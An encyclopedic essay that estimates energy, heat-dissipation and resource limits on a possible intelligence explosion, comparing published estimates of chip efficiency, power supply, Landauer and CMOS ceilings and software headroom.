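# Energy, heat and resource limits on the size, duration and spread of a technological singularity

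## What a technological singularity is and which physical limits apply to it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that past trends can no longer be used to predict what comes next. Most versions of the idea centre on machine intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual task would also be better than humans at designing machines. It could build a more capable successor, which could then do the same, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already written, in 1958, of a conversation about technological progress approaching some "singularity" in human history. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised the term in a 1993 essay.

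Vinge's notes for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) describe a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Some readers have dismissed the idea of a technological singularity on the ground that nothing physical becomes infinite, as some quantity often does at a singularity in mathematics. A singularity in Vinge's sense can be finite, so one can ask how much energy it would take, how hot it would run and what would end it.

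### Nine meanings and their energy demands

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of the term from the literature. In a later essay, *Energy requirements of the singularity*, he asked how much energy a singularity would need under each of the nine meanings.

| Meaning | What happens | Energy demand |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy with it | Up or down, depending on efficiency |
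| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | Unknown |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems design still smarter ones | Unknown |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes to exist | Unknown |
| E. Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee the future from present knowledge | None implied |
| F. Phase transition | Society or intelligence takes on a new form of organisation | Perhaps a fixed amount, perhaps none |
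| G. Complexity disaster | Growth brings instability, and a crisis ends it | Steeply rising until the crisis |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | None in particular |
| I. Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | Not physically possible |

No entry specifies an amount of energy, and only the complexity disaster clearly implies rising energy demand. Its models describe a city or an economy whose output grows faster than its size. Growth runs into a shortage of resources, an innovation lifts the constraint, and the next shortage arrives sooner than the last. The physicist Didier Sornette, who works on such models, thinks a stable, knowledge-based economy could follow the final crisis, so even in this case demand need not keep rising.

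For meanings B, C and D, the energy needs depend on how much computation it takes to find a better design, which is unknown. They are modest if progress comes mostly from clever insights, but large if it takes something like an enormous machine-learning project. Whether accelerating change needs more energy is also undecided, because energy use stays flat when the number of computations per joule doubles as fast as the number of computations.

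Describing a singularity as a phase transition is an analogy. Water at its boiling point must absorb a fixed amount of heat to become steam, but some transitions, such as hot iron losing its magnetism, need no such heat. Sandberg suggests that a reorganisation of society might resemble either kind. Nobody has worked out what the free energy of a society would be, so the analogy cannot be used to estimate the energy required.

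The 2009 overview also makes two distinctions that apply across the nine labels and matter more for the physics than the labels do. A singularity may be local, with one system or a small group pulling ahead, or it may involve the whole economy. It may also unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

### Very fast growth and infinite growth

Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = x, in which a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size. The solution is x = x₀eᵗ, where x₀ is the starting value. Every tenfold increase takes the same time, about 2.3 units, and x is finite at every date.

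A small change in the equation gives a different kind of growth. Take dx/dt = x². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives −1/x = t − 1/x₀, and therefore

x = 1/(1/x₀ − t).

If dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1, x reaches 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. Each tenfold increase takes a tenth as long as the one before, and at t = 1 the formula has no finite value. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, or a blow-up. For dx/dt = xᵠ, any φ greater than 1 produces a blow-up, though with φ = 1.01 it occurs at t = 100 instead of t = 1.

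Two arguments for an intelligence explosion leave out electricity and heat. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, supposed that computing speed doubles for every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years. In a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, computing power per dollar doubles faster as the community of human and artificial computer scientists grows. Under Sandberg's assumptions, computing power in this model becomes infinite after four to five years, and cutting spending on AI to a hundredth delays this only to a little over 21 years.

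A growth model that becomes infinite at a finite date can still describe growth accurately for a long time and fail only near that date. The infinity is a sign that some factor missing from the model will take over before then. Sandberg therefore finds it too strict to choose equations that rule out such infinities, as some economists do because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. World population, for example, long fitted a curve of the form C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T, but it has departed from the curve since 1970.

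In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) defines a "singularity" as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and an "intelligence explosion" as a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. He expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in this strict sense, but he thinks this makes little difference. Present computers are so far from the physical limits that turning Earth into computronium, the best computer that a given amount of matter can form, would transform the world about as thoroughly as a true infinity.

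Hutter also shows how an infinity can come from the choice of scale. Suppose the skill of chess programs at time t equals t, on a scale where perfect play scores 1. Their skill rises steadily to 1 and stops there. If the same programs are scored by 1/(1 − skill) instead, their score grows without limit as t approaches 1. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so claims that it becomes infinite are hard to make precise. Energy, mass and information don't have this problem because they have agreed units: joules, kilograms and bits.

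It seems obvious that a cap on electric power would exclude a blow-up. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, show that a cap is not enough by itself. They write the growth of capability I as

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t).

Here φ is the amount of information processing per second that power, cooling, memory bandwidth and data links allow, and Φ(I) is the improvement that a system of capability I gets from each unit of processing. If φ stays finite and Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I, there is no blow-up; with constant φ, growth is at most exponential. If Φ grows like I², the inequality permits the blow-up of dx/dt = x² even in a data centre whose power never rises. A fixed power supply therefore rules out a blow-up only if smarter systems do not become disproportionately better at turning computation into further improvement. Whenever dI/dt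 is at least aIᵖ with p greater than 1, the blow-up comes no later than I₀¹⁻ᵖ/(a(p − 1)), where I₀ is the starting capability.

The exponent is measurable in principle, and Jafari and colleagues propose estimating it from records of benchmark scores, as the slope of log dI/dt against log I. Their analysis has two weaknesses. First, their power cap counts only operations that erase information, so a computer that avoided erasure would not be subject to it, though the caps on bandwidth would still apply. Second, the scale they recommend measures how close a system's error is to an irreducible floor. That scale has a finite maximum, so growth on it has to stop whatever the exponent was earlier, as in Hutter's chess example.

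### The physical limits

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at absolute temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a little above room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure releases heat because the basic laws of motion never lead two different starting states to the same end state. A bit that reads 0 after a reset may have been a 0 or a 1 before it, and the difference between those two histories has to persist somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. Charles Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, states the principle more generally, for any step in which two possible paths of a computation merge into one. An AND gate performs such a step, because three of its four possible inputs give the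 same output.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object that Landauer's principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics and so adds nothing to it. Bennett considers this the best of the objections and largely agrees that the principle follows from the second law, but he thinks it still helps to explain things. Earman and Norton's objection would not change the numerical limit, but Orly Shenker's would. She argues that a deterministic program only ever follows one path, so no paths really merge. Bennett replies that a mechanism built to accept either path must at some moment remove the barrier between them. The moving part then has twice as much room without having done any work, like a gas leaking into an empty chamber, and the loss occurs whichever path the machine took. I find that reply convincing for any device that works by removing such a barrier.

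A computer must also shed its heat, and in space it can do so steadily only by radiation. A perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 K that is 459 watts. Doubling the temperature multiplies the radiation by sixteen but only doubles the minimum energy needed to erase a bit (the Landauer limit), so the surface can carry away the heat of eight times as many erasures. Large machines are harder to cool because a sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only at its surface. If each cubic metre gives off q watts, the cooling-limited radius, the largest at which the surface can stay at temperature T, is 3σT⁴/q. For one kilowatt per cubic metre and 300 K, it is 1.4 metres. If pipes carry X watts out through each square metre of surface, the formula becomes 3X/q, as *Energy requirements of the singularity* points out,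 and the radius is still inversely proportional to q.

Latency is the time a signal needs to cross a system. Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal takes at least d/c to cover a distance d, or 3.3 nanoseconds per metre. A component that performs an operation every tenth of a nanosecond completes 33 operations before a signal can reach it from one metre away. Latency limits how closely the parts of a computer can work together, though not the total amount of computing, so large computers suit problems that split into nearly independent pieces.

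Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* starts from Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. Dividing the energy among more logic gates slows each gate proportionally, so the total stays the same. The computer holds this energy and need not use it up, so the same joule can serve one operation after another as long as it does not turn into heat. Ordinary computers fall far short of the limit because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles and plays no part in the computation. Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram computer, which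 computes with all its energy, reaches 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The Bekenstein bound limits the memory of a region of radius R that contains energy E to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For ordinary mass, this is 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre of radius. Engineers will meet other obstacles long before this one. A kilogram of matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, so even a memory with one bit on each nucleus would be about eighteen orders of magnitude below the bound for a radius of one metre.

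The bound matters mainly because it rules out infinite progress. In a time t, an expanding civilisation can reach at most a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light. If matter has the same average density everywhere, the mass inside grows as t³. The maximum amount of stored information is proportional to mass times radius, so it grows as t⁴. Exponential growth in stored information would eventually exceed this limit, so it cannot continue indefinitely. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed an exception, a collapsing universe in which information processing becomes infinite just before the end, but our universe does not appear to be of that kind.

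### Computing without erasure

Reversible computing avoids the heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasing bits. It never merges two states into one, so the machine could run backwards from its output to its input. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, and if the third bit starts at 0, the gate computes AND without losing its inputs. Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps can carry out any computation, provided the machine keeps a copy of its input. Energy flows from a store into the gate and back, and in some designs the heat per step falls towards zero as the machine slows down. The machine must still erase some bits, however. Noise flips bits at random, and correcting them requires recording where the errors are and later erasing that record, which releases at least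 kT ln 2 of heat per bit erased. The machine also needs blank memory. New memory made from raw material starts in a random state, and setting N random bits to zero releases at least N × kT ln 2 of heat.

Quantum computers also need energy to correct errors. *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction* (2026) treats the memory that stores the diagnosis of each error as a register that must be reset to a clean state for correction to continue, which takes a minimum amount of work. *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic* gives designs for reversible circuits that correct their own errors. Near the highest error rate they tolerate, these circuits need considerable numbers of extra bits and gates and produce considerable entropy.

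In *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, Levitin and Toffoli calculate that a reversible computer's minimum heat output per second grows with the square of its speed if the probability of an error per step stays the same. Four such machines running at half speed would therefore do twice the work of one machine at full speed, for the same minimum heat. This favours large, slow computers over small, fast ones, provided that the work can be split and that slower operation does not bring more errors per step.

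Almost all current data processing releases far more heat than Landauer's principle requires. But according to Bennett, the copying of DNA into RNA in living cells appears to be nearly reversible. Engineers have also built electronic circuits on reversible principles that give off noticeably less heat than conventional ones.

### Rates, stocks and the quantities to compare

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but it restricts how many bits can be erased only when energy or power is limited. Resource limits are of two kinds. Some limit a rate, measured in watts, such as the output of a power station or the heat a surface can radiate. Growth that reaches such a limit levels off, and the activity can continue at that level for as long as the supply lasts. Others limit a stock, such as fuel or matter, measured in joules or kilograms. An activity that depends on a stock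 ends when the stock runs out.

Growing consumption shortens the life of a stock. A fuel reserve that would last 1,000 years at the present rate of use lasts about 61 years if consumption doubles every ten years. Finding a second reserve of the same size adds only about ten more years. Expansion into new territory brings in fresh stocks, but the speed of light prevents the supply from growing faster than a power of time, so exponential growth in consumption has to end with or without expansion.

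Four quantities describe a singularity in physical terms. Its size is the mass and radius of the matter taking part, the power it uses and the computing it does. Its intensity is the power used per kilogram, which the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson calls energy rate density. Its duration is the time from the start of the rapid change until some limit ends it. Its spread is how far and how fast the process extends beyond where it began.

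Size, intensity and duration are linked because the energy consumed equals mass times intensity times duration. With a fixed store of energy, a system of a given mass that runs ten times as intensely lasts a tenth as long. Cooling also links size to intensity, because the largest radius that can be cooled shrinks as the heat output per cubic metre rises.

How far a singularity spreads depends more on the kind of growth. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes increasingly efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers of fixed efficiency take over more matter. The inward explosion stops when all the matter has become computronium, the most efficient computing material possible, and the outward one stops when no accessible matter is left. Computing has so far grown in both ways, through more machines and faster ones.

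## An intelligence explosion running on electronic chips

An intelligence explosion on electronic chips could grow in both of Hutter's directions at once, inward as AI systems design better chips and programs, and outward as factories make more chips. Its effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) is the product of the power supply in watts, the operations a chip performs per joule, and the useful results the software gets from each operation. Energy limits the power supply directly and operations per joule through waste heat. It does not limit software efficiency, so effective compute could grow a lot on a fixed power supply if software has enough room to improve.

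### Power and computing in 2026

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their demand grew by 17 per cent that year, and demand from AI-focused centres grew by 50 per cent. Total world electricity demand grew by only 3 per cent, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand, and that AI-focused centres will use three times as much as in 2025.

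The largest single AI data centers now draw about as much power as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts of working computing equipment in November 2026. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene has 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

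The chip maker NVIDIA gives a peak of 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second in AI training for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin processors. The operations use four-bit numbers, which are imprecise but good enough for much AI work. Dividing by the site's power gives 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume. Total demand is still rising because people use AI more and because reasoning, video generation and agentic tasks (in which a program acts through many steps) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query.

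### The case for an early barrier

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Stiefel and Coggan argue that energy makes superintelligence highly unlikely on present chips, which would stop an explosion before it got going. They estimate the power that an artificial superintelligence would need as

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s.

E(brain) is the power a human brain uses, 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of human brains the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to exceed them. Stiefel and Coggan set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. They set G at 8 billion, reasoning that human progress comes from whole societies, but also give a result for G = 1.

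The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so simulating one at the same speed would draw 2.7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan conclude from this that the brain is 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient. They then multiply by 3 × 10⁴, because the simulation ran that many times slower than a real brain, to get f = 2.7 × 10¹³.

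With these inputs, the equation gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts for a machine that outdoes all of humanity, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. A machine that outdoes one person would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Both results are four times too high, because the derivation divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10⁸ instead of 2.25 × 10⁸. The argument still holds, since even the corrected figure for outdoing one person is about 200 times US generating capacity.

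The equation is harder to reconcile with what AI systems already do. It implies that matching one human brain takes 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts. All the world's data centres together, at 55 gigawatts, could then match only about 17 million neurons, or about 70 million with the slip corrected, which is fewer than the 100 million in a mouse. Yet part of that power runs AI systems that answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks for large numbers of people at once.

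Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this as a test. They exclude success in limited domains, such as written text, and count only a machine that reproduces the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. That position was easier to defend in 2023, before reasoning and agentic systems were widely used. It is stronger for physical work. They note that even building a footpath was beyond any AI of 2023, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI.

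A more basic objection is that the Blue Brain figure measures the energy needed to simulate a brain's biology, which may be far more than the energy needed to do what a brain does. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but say it must carry out "the same amount of computation". They allow for a thousandfold saving from leaving out precise biological detail, but consider it too small to matter.

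With newer chips, the thousandfold saving does matter for the single-person case. The Blue Brain machine performed 5.4 × 10⁹ operations per joule. A Rubin site performs 8 × 10¹¹, about 150 times as many, in a number format more precise than four bits. Once the slip is corrected and both the newer chips and the thousandfold saving are included, a machine that outdoes one person would need 1.6 gigawatts, roughly one and a half times the capacity at New Carlisle. Outdoing eight billion people would still take 1.3 × 10¹⁹ watts, about seventy times all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

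So the early barrier now depends on the factor of 8 billion, which is hard to defend. Stiefel and Coggan themselves say that ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one. An explosion in Good's sense also starts once machines outdo the people who design them, who number far fewer than 8 billion.

The value of f may be wrong by much more than any of these corrections. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 10 watts. A Rubin site needs about 700 watts for that many four-bit operations, which makes f about 70. The equation then gives 2.6 kilowatts for outdoing one person and 20 terawatts for outdoing humanity, slightly more than humanity's average power use in 2010. Whether f is closer to 70 or to 2.7 × 10¹³ depends on how much of the chemistry inside a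 neuron contributes to thought. Nobody has settled that question, but the performance of current AI systems, which run on 55 gigawatts or less, fits the lower figure much better.

In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield estimates the energy needed to breed a human-level AI by artificial evolution, in which a computer creates many candidate creatures, tests them and keeps the best. He estimates that simulating and testing one creature with a human-sized brain would take 0.1 exajoules (10¹⁷ joules). Multiplying by a million to account for populations, generations and failed attempts gives 100,000 exajoules, about 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

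The estimate may well be right for evolution, but AI developers train their systems rather than evolve them. A training run of 10²⁹ operations would use 0.007 exajoules on Rubin processors running at their peak rate, as much as a one-gigawatt site consumes in 83 days. Real runs fall short of the peak rate and would take longer.

Winfield also compares the energy a person and a machine used for the same task, a two-hour game of Go in 2016. Lee Sedol burned about 170 Calories, while AlphaGo, which beat him, used around 50,000 times as much energy. Counting only the 12 watts used by his brain raises the ratio to about 400,000. Stiefel and Coggan's f implies a ratio more than sixty million times higher than that.

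### Ecology and resources

In *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, Peacock (2017) argues that technology depends on a healthy biosphere and that forecasters of a singularity such as Ray Kurzweil greatly underestimate the danger from climate change and the loss of species. He favours further work on information technology but warns against counting on hypothetical AI to solve the ecological crisis because, unlike human ingenuity, it has no record of getting our species through earlier ones.

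Peacock also cites research on energy return on investment, the energy that a source delivers divided by the energy used to obtain it. A source with a return of 20 leaves 95 per cent of its output for other uses, and one with a return of 2 leaves half. If the easily extracted deposits run out and no source with as high a return replaces them, a society has less energy left for chip factories, even if its gross production stays the same.

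This argument is about the near future and does not establish a limit on computation. AI's contribution to the problem also looks modest so far. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, some 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total, and estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in that year. Known uses of AI could save about 3 per cent of final energy consumption if industry adopted them widely. An ecological collapse would stop an intelligence explosion, but AI's power consumption is unlikely to cause one within the next decade.

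In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) gives limited resources as one of five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will become several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. His example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Denser chips need more power, and a circuit overheats if too much energy passes through it. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which makes them hard to manufacture and exposes them to quantum effects. Thorstad expects any path to better AI to run into resource limits and physical laws in a similar way.

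Chips have become hotter. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027, when a rack the size of a refrigerator could draw as much power as 65 households. But the energy needed for each operation kept falling, so the same amount of power could do more computing. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), whom Thorstad criticises, had already conceded that physics forbids indefinite growth and argued that an explosion could happen within those limits. Thorstad's resource argument therefore depends on the limits being close, but he does not specify in it where they are.

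His argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In an intelligence explosion that needs new hardware, mining, power generation and factory construction could be the slow part.

### How much room is left

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. Its estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

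| Loop | Delay before the gain feeds back | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: AI improves algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new system, less for small adjustments | About 50% | 12 to 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology: AI designs better chips | Many months to refit factories and make the chips | About 65% | About 6 |
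| Chip production: AI and robots make more chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 on Earth, 9 more with all the Sun's output |

A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then arrives sooner than the last. Forethought estimates that each doubling of effort on software yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the software loop could easily accelerate or fail to. For chips, each doubling of effort has historically yielded about five doublings of computing per dollar.

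Thorstad uses much the same history of chips to argue the opposite, citing an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued because research effort grew eighteenfold to compensate, which amounts to about four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Although good ideas became harder to find, the return on extra effort was still high enough for acceleration. However, the effort included money and equipment as well as thought, and AI researchers could multiply the thought much faster than the equipment.

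Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much room for improvement is left in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they present as a rough research note. For software, they estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. They suppose that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train, assuming that it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If an operation is worth the same in a brain and in GPT-6, people learn with 100,000 times less computation, so software has room to improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

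They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and the material they learn from could be much better. The brain also evolved by blind search and was limited to biological materials. Together with the first 5, this makes a total of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. Forethought gives 12 in the body of its later essay, where it adds 7 instead of 8 to the first 5.

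Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An operation that takes in two eight-bit numbers and returns one erases 8 bits, which Davidson and colleagues round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They assume present chips perform 10¹³ operations per joule, so the gap is 6.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 6.

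Their estimate for chip production is in effect an estimate of energy supply. They reckon that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply another 3,000 times. Together, these give a factor of 300,000, a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing everything the Sun emits would add another factor of a billion. If AI-focused data centres triple their consumption by 2030, as the IEA projects, that will use up about half an order of magnitude of the five available on Earth.

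The software figure is the largest of the three but also the weakest. No physical law supports it, and the part added for improvements on the brain spans eight orders of magnitude. The first part is also uncertain, because it depends on how much computing a brain does. A lifetime total of 10²⁴ operations corresponds to about 10¹⁵ a second for thirty years. Estimating the brain's work from the Blue Brain simulation, as Stiefel and Coggan do, gives a total of about 4 × 10³² operations. An AI trained with 10²⁹ operations would then already learn with less computation than a person, and the first part's five orders of magnitude would disappear.

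The chip-technology figure is based on well-established physics but could be off by perhaps two or three orders of magnitude, depending on how many bits an operation erases. The production figures are based on easily measured energy flows, but it is uncertain whether they can be reached in practice, because that would take automated industry on a vast scale and, beyond Earth, computers in orbit.

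Adding the logarithms gives 19 orders of magnitude for software and chip technology together, 24 with production on Earth and 33 with the whole output of the Sun. The gains in capability would be less dramatic if the recent relationship between effective compute and capability continues. Software would provide about four advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, chip technology two more, and production on Earth another two. Thorstad similarly notes that exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains in performance across chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

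The room for software improvement also affects how long an explosion could last. Thirteen orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings. Effective training compute was doubling about every three months when Forethought wrote, and at that rate 43 doublings would take almost eleven years. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about a hundred times that pace, or one doubling a day. At that speed, software would reach its limit in six weeks. Forethought also describes a scenario in which a software explosion slows after only about three orders of magnitude. Further growth would then need more hardware and power, so energy would matter much sooner.

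### The distance from a current chip to the Landauer limit

A Rubin site in 2026 performs 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, so each operation uses 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The gap between this and the Landauer limit depends on how many bits an operation erases. If it erases 100 bits, the minimum at 300 K is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and the site uses about 250,000 times that (5.4 orders of magnitude). If it erases 10,000 bits, the site uses about 2,500 times the minimum (3.4 orders of magnitude).

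Both assumptions exceed the 10 bits of Davidson and colleagues and are probably more realistic for practical hardware. Takahashi estimates that the loss for N-bit numbers ranges from N bits in an ideal design built from reversible gates to N log N bits in a more realistic one. Real chips lose much more because they also spend energy moving data and controlling the calculation. The comparison also uses NVIDIA's peak figure for four-bit numbers. With sixteen-bit numbers, the same site performs about a ninth as many operations per joule.

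Transistors of the present kind will probably stop improving well before the Landauer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate a ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They write the energy of one operation as

E = Q × N₁ + C × L × N₂ × V².

The first term is the heat from switching transistors. Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N₁ is the number of switching events per operation. Reliable switching needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum, because random thermal motion would otherwise flip the transistor too often. A simple circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers has about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each operation, N₁ is 30, and control circuits could raise it to 3,000.

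The second term is the energy for charging the wires. C is the capacitance of a wire per unit length, L the average wire length, N₂ the number of wires charged and V the voltage. Wires use a growing share of a chip's energy, because transistors have shrunk while the capacitance of a wire per centimetre has hardly changed in fifteen years. Lowering the voltage would save the most energy, because this term depends on the square of the voltage. Designers could perhaps lower it from about 0.7 volts today to 0.1. Below that, there would be too little difference between a transistor that is on and one that is off.

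Ho and colleagues sampled these quantities at random from wide ranges and obtained a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. That is roughly 200 times more efficient than the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI processor of 2023. Davidson and colleagues use the same estimate when they allow for about two orders of magnitude of progress within the present technology. The ceiling is about 340 times more efficient than a Rubin site on four-bit operations and about 180 times more efficient on sixteen-bit ones.

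The CMOS ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a training run of 10²⁹ operations costs about $200 million on Rubin processors at their peak rate. At the ceiling it would cost about $600,000, and could fall further only if electricity became cheaper or a new technology replaced CMOS. The ceiling does not apply to optical, analogue or reversible hardware.

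In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg assumed that computations per joule would keep doubling every 1.57 years and calculated that chips would reach the Landauer limit around 2048. His rate is close to the actual rate from 1946 to 2000. Since 2000, each doubling has taken about 2.7 years, according to the studies that Ho and colleagues cite. The table starts from a Rubin site in 2026 and shows when chips would reach each ceiling at both rates.

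| Ceiling | Improvement on a 2026 site | Doubling every 1.57 years | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present transistor technology | 340 times | 2039 | 2049 |
| Landauer limit, 10,000 bits per operation | 2,500 times | 2044 | 2056 |
| Landauer limit, 100 bits per operation | 250,000 times | 2054 | 2074 |

Sandberg's date therefore looks too early for the Landauer limit unless an operation erases thousands of bits and the old pace of improvement returns. At the slower pace, present transistors would reach their own limit close to that date. All the dates assume that improvement continues at the pace human engineers have kept up, and an intelligence explosion could bring them forward by decades.

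### Delays and ceilings

The power shortage that AI companies already complain of is mostly a shortage of equipment and permits, not a physical limit. The IEA lists slow grid connections, overloaded planning systems, local opposition and a lack of gas turbines, for which orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is also scarce and will probably remain so until at least the end of 2027. These bottlenecks have made the agency's more aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely, but it sees possible faster growth after 2030, once investment has relieved them.

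Some developers in the United States are bypassing the grid by building gas-fired plants on site. The IEA expects such plants to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly there. Running without the grid is expensive because a site needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand to be reliable. Even so, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

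Such delays affect the timing of an explosion much more than its final size, because a five-year queue for a grid connection doesn't change the Landauer limit or the Sun's output. The queue would slow the chip-production loop, which needs new power for every new chip, more than the software loop. If AI researchers doubled the efficiency of software every three months, it would become about a million times more efficient over those five years without any additional power.

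That assumes they could do the research on the computers they already had. New algorithms need testing, and large tests need many chips, so Thorstad's bottleneck could return. If a tenth of the research consisted of experiments that could not be shortened, progress would speed up at most tenfold until more chips arrived. A delay could also reduce the final size of the intelligence explosion if something ended it during the wait, such as the ecological breakdown that Peacock fears.

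Growth through more power reaches its limits sooner than growth through software. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If chips keep doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years, power at the record site has to double about every nine months to maintain that pace. A site that started at one gigawatt would, in a little under nine years, need as much electricity as the world is likely to use in 2030. Long before that, growth would depend on how fast industry could build new power plants.

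## Industrial growth on Earth and the first computers in orbit

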